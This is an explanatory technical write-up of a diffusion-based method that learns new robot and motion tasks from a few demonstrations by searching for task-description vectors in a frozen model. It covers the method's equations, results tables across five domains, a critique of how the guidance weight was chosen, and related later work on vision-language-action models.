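Netanyahu and colleagues use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. During pretraining, the algorithm mixes a recorded trajectory with random noise $\epsilon$ and trains a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to estimate the noise from the mixture. The amount of noise ranges from almost none to enough to hide nearly all of the recording. To generate a new trajectory, the computer starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the estimated noise until a clean trajectory remains.

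The network also receives the starting state and the task description, which T5, a language model, has converted into a vector. One time in ten, the algorithm replaces the description with a blank one, $c_\emptyset$, so the network also learns what behaviour looks like when nobody has specified a task. The pretraining objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left\Vert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,c',s_0,k)\right\Vert^2\right],$$

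where $x_k$ is the trajectory at noise level $k$ and $c'$ is either the true description or the blank one.

To generate behaviour for a task, the method combines two estimates:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_k,c_\emptyset) + w\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_k,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,c_\emptyset)\right].$$

(This leaves out $s_0$ and $k$ for brevity.) The term in brackets is the difference that the description makes, and a guidance weight $w$ greater than 1 exaggerates it.

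### Searching for the description

For a new task, the algorithm adds noise to the demonstrations in the same way, but adjusts the description instead of the network. The description starts as random numbers, and the algorithm uses gradient descent to reduce the network's error in estimating the noise.

Suppose the model generates just one number, the column where the robot ends its trip, which is 5 in the demonstrations. At one noise level, the mixture is 0.8 times the true column plus 0.6 times the noise, so noise of −1 gives a mixture of 3.4. If the description stands for column 1, the network attributes the remaining $3.4-0.8=2.6$ to noise and estimates the noise as $2.6/0.6=4.33$. The squared error is 28.4 for column 1, 7.1 for column 3 and zero for column 5. The search can therefore move gradually from a bad description to a good one, provided that the network can also interpret the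 descriptions in between.

In practice, the method usually searches for two vectors, $\tilde c_1$ and $\tilde c_2$, and can learn a weight for each:

$$\min_{\tilde c_1,\tilde c_2,w_1,w_2}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left\Vert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,c_\emptyset)-\sum_{j=1}^{2}w_j\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\tilde c_j)-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,c_\emptyset)\right)\right\Vert^2\right].$$

The search can take one to two hours, but each task needs it only once. The model can then generate the new behaviour from other starting states. Adding a term for a description from training combines the new behaviour with a known one, such as jumping jacks with walking.

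### From generated states to actions

The model produces only states, so a planner chooses the actions. In the navigation experiments, the planner pushes the agent from its current state toward the state the model predicts five steps later. On the real robot, the model predicts gripper positions, and the planner moves the arm in a straight line from one to the next. In both cases, the model plans again from new observations as the task progresses.

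The driving planner simulates five possible actions (changing lanes to the left or right, speeding up, slowing down and doing nothing), rules out any that would cause an immediate crash, and picks the remaining action whose outcome is closest to the predicted next state. The method learns a task without acting in the environment, but its driving results depend on access to a simulator.

Other systems divide the problem in a similar way. *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* (2026) joins short pieces of generated video into a long plan and recovers the actions from consecutive frames. But it needs an image of the goal and doesn't infer the task from demonstrations.

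### Results in five domains

Netanyahu and colleagues compared their method with four alternatives. The cloned policy predicts one state at a time and, unusually, learns a new task as their method does, by searching for a description with its weights frozen. The variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress recordings into short codes and rebuild them. It searches for a code for the new task but doesn't use the written descriptions. The in-context model reads the demonstrations as input, and the language baseline gives the diffusion model a written description of the new task. The table shows percentages.

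| Test | Demonstrations per task | Diffusion with search | Cloning with search | VAE with search | In-context | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrangements of shapes | 5 | 82 | 67 | 8 | – | 20 |
| Navigation, new colour and shape pairs | 5 | 73 | 46 | 60 | 57 | 63 |
| Human motion, chosen as the best version | 2–3 | 73.3 | 26.7 | 0 | – | – |
| Human motion, recognisable | 2–3 | 80 | 40 | 26.7 | – | – |
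| Roundabout, completed | 5 | 24 | 4 | 24 | 0 | – |
| Roundabout, crashed (lower is better) | 5 | 32 | 64 | 48 | 16 | – |

In the first domain, the model places a circle, a triangle and a square on a flat board. It trained on about 11,000 arrangements, each described by one relation between two shapes, "right of" or "above". The new arrangements were four versions of "diagonal to" and one in which all three shapes lie on a circle of fixed size. Accuracy averaged about 92% on the four diagonals but was 44% on the circular arrangement, which was much harder. The scoring was lenient, since a shape could lie up to two units from the diagonal on a board five units wide. The method also reached 90% on new combinations of two training relations and 80% on combinations of a learned diagonal with a training relation.

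Much of the success here comes from searching for a description, because the cloned policy also searches for one and gets 67%, with overlapping error bars. An arrangement is a single state, so the cloned policy's errors cannot compound. In navigation, where the cloned policy has to generate a whole path, it did no better than choosing between the two objects at random.

The navigation model trained on about 900 trips to red objects, yellow objects, bowls and cubes. The new tasks were to reach a purple cone or one of the four colour and shape combinations, such as a red bowl. The purple cone is the most interesting case because purple objects and cones appeared in the training data but were never the goal. The second object in each test shared the target's colour or shape, so one attribute wasn't always enough to identify the target.

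For human motion, the model trained on 2,210 recordings from a public motion-capture database, with 14 joints per body. It then learned jumping jacks and breaststroke from three recordings each and chopping wood from two. Five volunteers voted on the generated motions. If each voted once per action, the 73.3% in the table would be 11 of 15 votes. The method's motions were noisy but covered the widest range of movement, whereas the language baseline's motions turned into walking. The test did not simulate physical forces on a body, so it shows that the model can generate poses in the right order but not that a robot could perform them.

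The roundabout results are weak. The model trained on motorways, exits, merging and left turns at intersections, then had to take the second exit of a roundabout. It succeeded on 12 of 50 attempts, no more often than the VAE, although it crashed less. The in-context model crashed least but never got through the roundabout.

The real robot arm was trained on 214 demonstrations of four tasks, including pushing a green circle to an orange triangle on a table and placing the circle on a book. The new task, learned from ten demonstrations, was to push the circle to the triangle on top of the book. The arm succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts (55%) with the learned description and 3 of 20 (15%) with the old one, where it often failed because it pushed the book instead of the circle. If both descriptions worked equally well, a gap this large would occur in about 2% of such comparisons. The test didn't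 include a cloned policy or an in-context model, so it doesn't compare ways of using the demonstrations.

### Why the paper gives two accuracies

The paper reports 82% for new arrangements in its main text and 77% in its comparison of one and two vectors. Both figures are for two vectors, but the 82% comes from fixing the guidance weight at 1.2 and the 77% from learning the weights along with the vectors. The corresponding figures for navigation are 73% and 67%.

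An appendix shows how much this choice matters:

| Guidance weight | New arrangements | Navigation | Roundabout completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 82% | 64% | 18% |
| 1.4 | 80% | 66% | 14% |
| 1.6 | 66% | 73% | 4% |
| 1.8 | 61% | 63% | 10% |
| Learned | 77% | 67% | 24% |

The main results use the best row for each domain, and the researchers appear to have chosen it by its score on the same tests. This makes the method look somewhat better than it would on a task where nobody could try five settings first. The learned weights avoid this problem and still beat every alternative's average on arrangements and navigation. But at a weight of 1.8, the method would have scored below the cloned policy on arrangements.

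### Why two vectors work better than one

Using two vectors improved the average in every comparison. All of these figures use learned weights.

| Test | One vector | Two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangements, new combinations | 28% | 75% |
| Arrangements, new relations | 49% | 77% |
| Arrangements, new relation plus a training relation | 38% | 73% |
| Navigation, new combinations | 52% | 68% |
| Navigation, new starting states | 54% | 67% |
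| Roundabout completed | 14% | 24% |

With only one vector, the jumping jacks didn't raise and lower both arms.

A diffusion model's noise estimate points along the slope of a log-probability, so adding two adjustments roughly amounts to multiplying probabilities:

$$p(\tau\mid\tilde c_1,\tilde c_2)\;\propto\; p(\tau)\left(\frac{p(\tau\mid\tilde c_1)}{p(\tau)}\right)^{w_1}\left(\frac{p(\tau\mid\tilde c_2)}{p(\tau)}\right)^{w_2}.$$

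Suppose a trip on the grid is equally likely to end in any of the 25 cells when the description is blank. "Right-hand column" puts 80% of the probability on the five cells in that column, and "top row" does the same for the top row. Each description makes its own cells four times as likely as the blank description does, and the others a quarter as likely. Multiplying these factors gives $4\times4=16$ for the top-right corner, 1 for the other eight cells in the column and row, and 1/16 for the remaining sixteen. With weights of 1, the trip ends in the corner 64% of the time, although neither description mentions the corner. With weights of 2, this rises to 97%.

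Two vectors let the model express "both of these" while responding to each vector in a way it learned during training. A single vector would have to describe both at once, which no training description did. Two vectors may also help because they give the search more numbers to adjust, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

The learned vectors only sometimes divide a task's relations between them. For a line of shapes, one vector on its own produced "circle right of triangle" in 92% of samples, and the other produced "triangle right of square" in 64%. For "square right of circle and triangle above circle", a single vector produced the first relation in 90% of samples and the second in 60%, while the other vector was nearly useless. Accuracy on that task was only 32%. Netanyahu and colleagues suspect that the learned weights can shrink to zero or grow too large because nothing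 in the objective constrains them.

Addition also has limits that better training of the weights wouldn't remove. In *Factored Diffusion Policies*, Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) prove that the sum is close to the correct result for every combination if the parts of a task are nearly independent once the robot's observation and action are known. In their simulated drone races, the track mostly determines the drone's direction and the size of the gates mostly determines its speed, so the two factors can be added. The drone passed 26 of 30 gates (87%) on combinations of track and gate size that it hadn't trained on. When the researchers made the two factors interact, the pass rate fell to 37%. Giving the same network both factors at once avoided the drop.

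On the grid, for example, addition can't express the order of events, because "reach blue" plus "reach red" is the same sum as "reach red" plus "reach blue". To learn "blue, then red", the search would need a vector that already encodes an order.

### How new jumping jacks are

Netanyahu and colleagues plotted the learned vectors alongside the training descriptions. The vectors for jumping jacks, the roundabout and the new arrangements all lie fairly close to training descriptions. The researchers take this as a sign that the model produces something new from the kind of input it trained on. The plot uses t-SNE, which reduces vectors with many dimensions to two. This method mostly preserves which points are neighbours but can distort larger distances, so the plot can't establish whether a learned vector lies between the training descriptions or just outside them.

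If the known parts are the labelled actions, jumping jacks are a new skill outside the family, since no training recording showed them. But they are a new combination if the parts are leg and arm movements, because the training data included every other action in the database, such as jumping, and very likely someone raising both arms. The experiment with one vector fits this second reading, since the arm movement went missing.

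The other tasks differ in how far they depart from the training data. The robot's task joins a known push to a known surface, and the roundabout combines familiar manoeuvres on an unfamiliar road. The diagonal is more than a simple combination of "right of" and "above". In the training data, "right of" meant that the shapes were also nearly level, and "above" meant that one was almost directly over the other. Shapes that satisfied both definitions would overlap unless one was much smaller than the other, and the training data excluded overlaps. The model still managed the diagonal. The circle departs furthest from the training data, because it involves all three shapes at once and every training relation involved two. It also had by far the lowest accuracy of the new relations, which the paper attributes to its distance from the training distribution.

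The starting states used for testing sometimes differed only slightly from the target demonstrations. For human motion, they were the last poses in those demonstrations. The navigation and driving experiments tested the narrow claim better because they used 50 new starting states.

### What this implies for learned rewards

None of the four alternatives infers a reward, so the experiments don't test whether rewards are limited to previously seen behaviour. They show that Netanyahu and colleagues' method can go beyond the target demonstrations when it is pretrained on related tasks. With such pretraining, MandRIL, PEMIRL and SMILe can also do this by inferring rewards. A fair comparison would give one of those methods the same pretraining recordings and the same few demonstrations, and report how much practice it needed, since Netanyahu and colleagues' method needs none. Liu and Zhang's MPG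 would now be a natural candidate for this comparison.

This approach also shares PEMIRL's main limit. PEMIRL's hidden variable can only select a reward that its trained network can express, and the vector here can only select a behaviour that the trained model can generate, so the new task can't be too different from the training tasks.

Freezing the model can also help. Suppose the model was trained on trips to coloured objects by many routes, with descriptions that never mentioned the route. Given the three trips to the red ball, the search can find a vector for "go to red", but probably not one for "along the bottom and then up the right-hand side". The robot would then take a direct route from (2, 4), as it would with a reward that cannot describe routes. If the training data also included trips to corners, it would again be unclear whether the task was to reach the ball or its corner.

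A correct reward is more useful than a frozen model when the dynamics change, because the robot can use the reward to practise again. A frozen model that never trained with obstacles may keep generating paths through a new block, and a planner that follows those paths will get stuck.

### Later work with frozen models

Since 2024, researchers have tested related ideas on other models, although none of the following studies repeats the original five experiments. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) presents a model that infers a new task from a single episode, also without changing any weights. After learning a set of operations and which ones tend to follow each other, the model could solve tasks four times as long as any in training, even with feedback at only a few steps. Without the learned rules about order, sparse feedback was not enough. This is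 a clearer case of productivity than anything in Netanyahu and colleagues' experiments, although the tasks were abstract rules rather than movements.

The gains are smaller in *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where refining a task vector with five example trajectories raised the average return on simulated robot-arm tasks by about 5%, from 1,318 to 1,385, while the policy's weights stayed fixed. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, replacing the examples in the prompt with two vectors added to the input.

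*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025) studies $\pi_0$, a vision-language-action model that could put cream cheese in a bowl and a bowl on a cabinet but usually failed to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Li ran the model on recordings of each known task and averaged its internal activity into one vector per task. While the robot performed a new task, Li gradually shifted the model from one known task's vector to the other's. Success on 20 new combinations rose from 9% to 83%. Switching only the instruction partway through, from one task's to the other's, gave 69%. The model could therefore already make the necessary movements but usually didn't combine them without help.

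Unlike Netanyahu and colleagues' search, this method requires a person to choose the two tasks. Blending over time also puts the tasks in order, which adding two fixed vectors cannot do. But the layouts in these tests matched the training scenes. When Li moved the target objects to unfamiliar places in another set of tasks, $\pi_0$ and three similar models failed every time. The arm went to the object's old position and picked up whatever was there. A model can therefore do well on new combinations of tasks while depending completely on object positions it saw in training.

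*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) comes closer to the original method. It learns an input for $\pi_{0.5}$, the successor to $\pi_0$, from ten demonstrations of a task while the model's weights stay frozen. The learned input helped with two tasks at which the model had succeeded 5% of the time, moving an object from a counter to a cabinet and turning on a tap. On a third task, opening a drawer, the model already succeeded 30% of the time, and the learned input made it worse. The training error did not show this problem, because it was as low for the drawer task as for the other two. According to the paper, the same fixed input affects the model in every situation, and here it replaced a skill learned from broad training with one overfitted to ten demonstrations.
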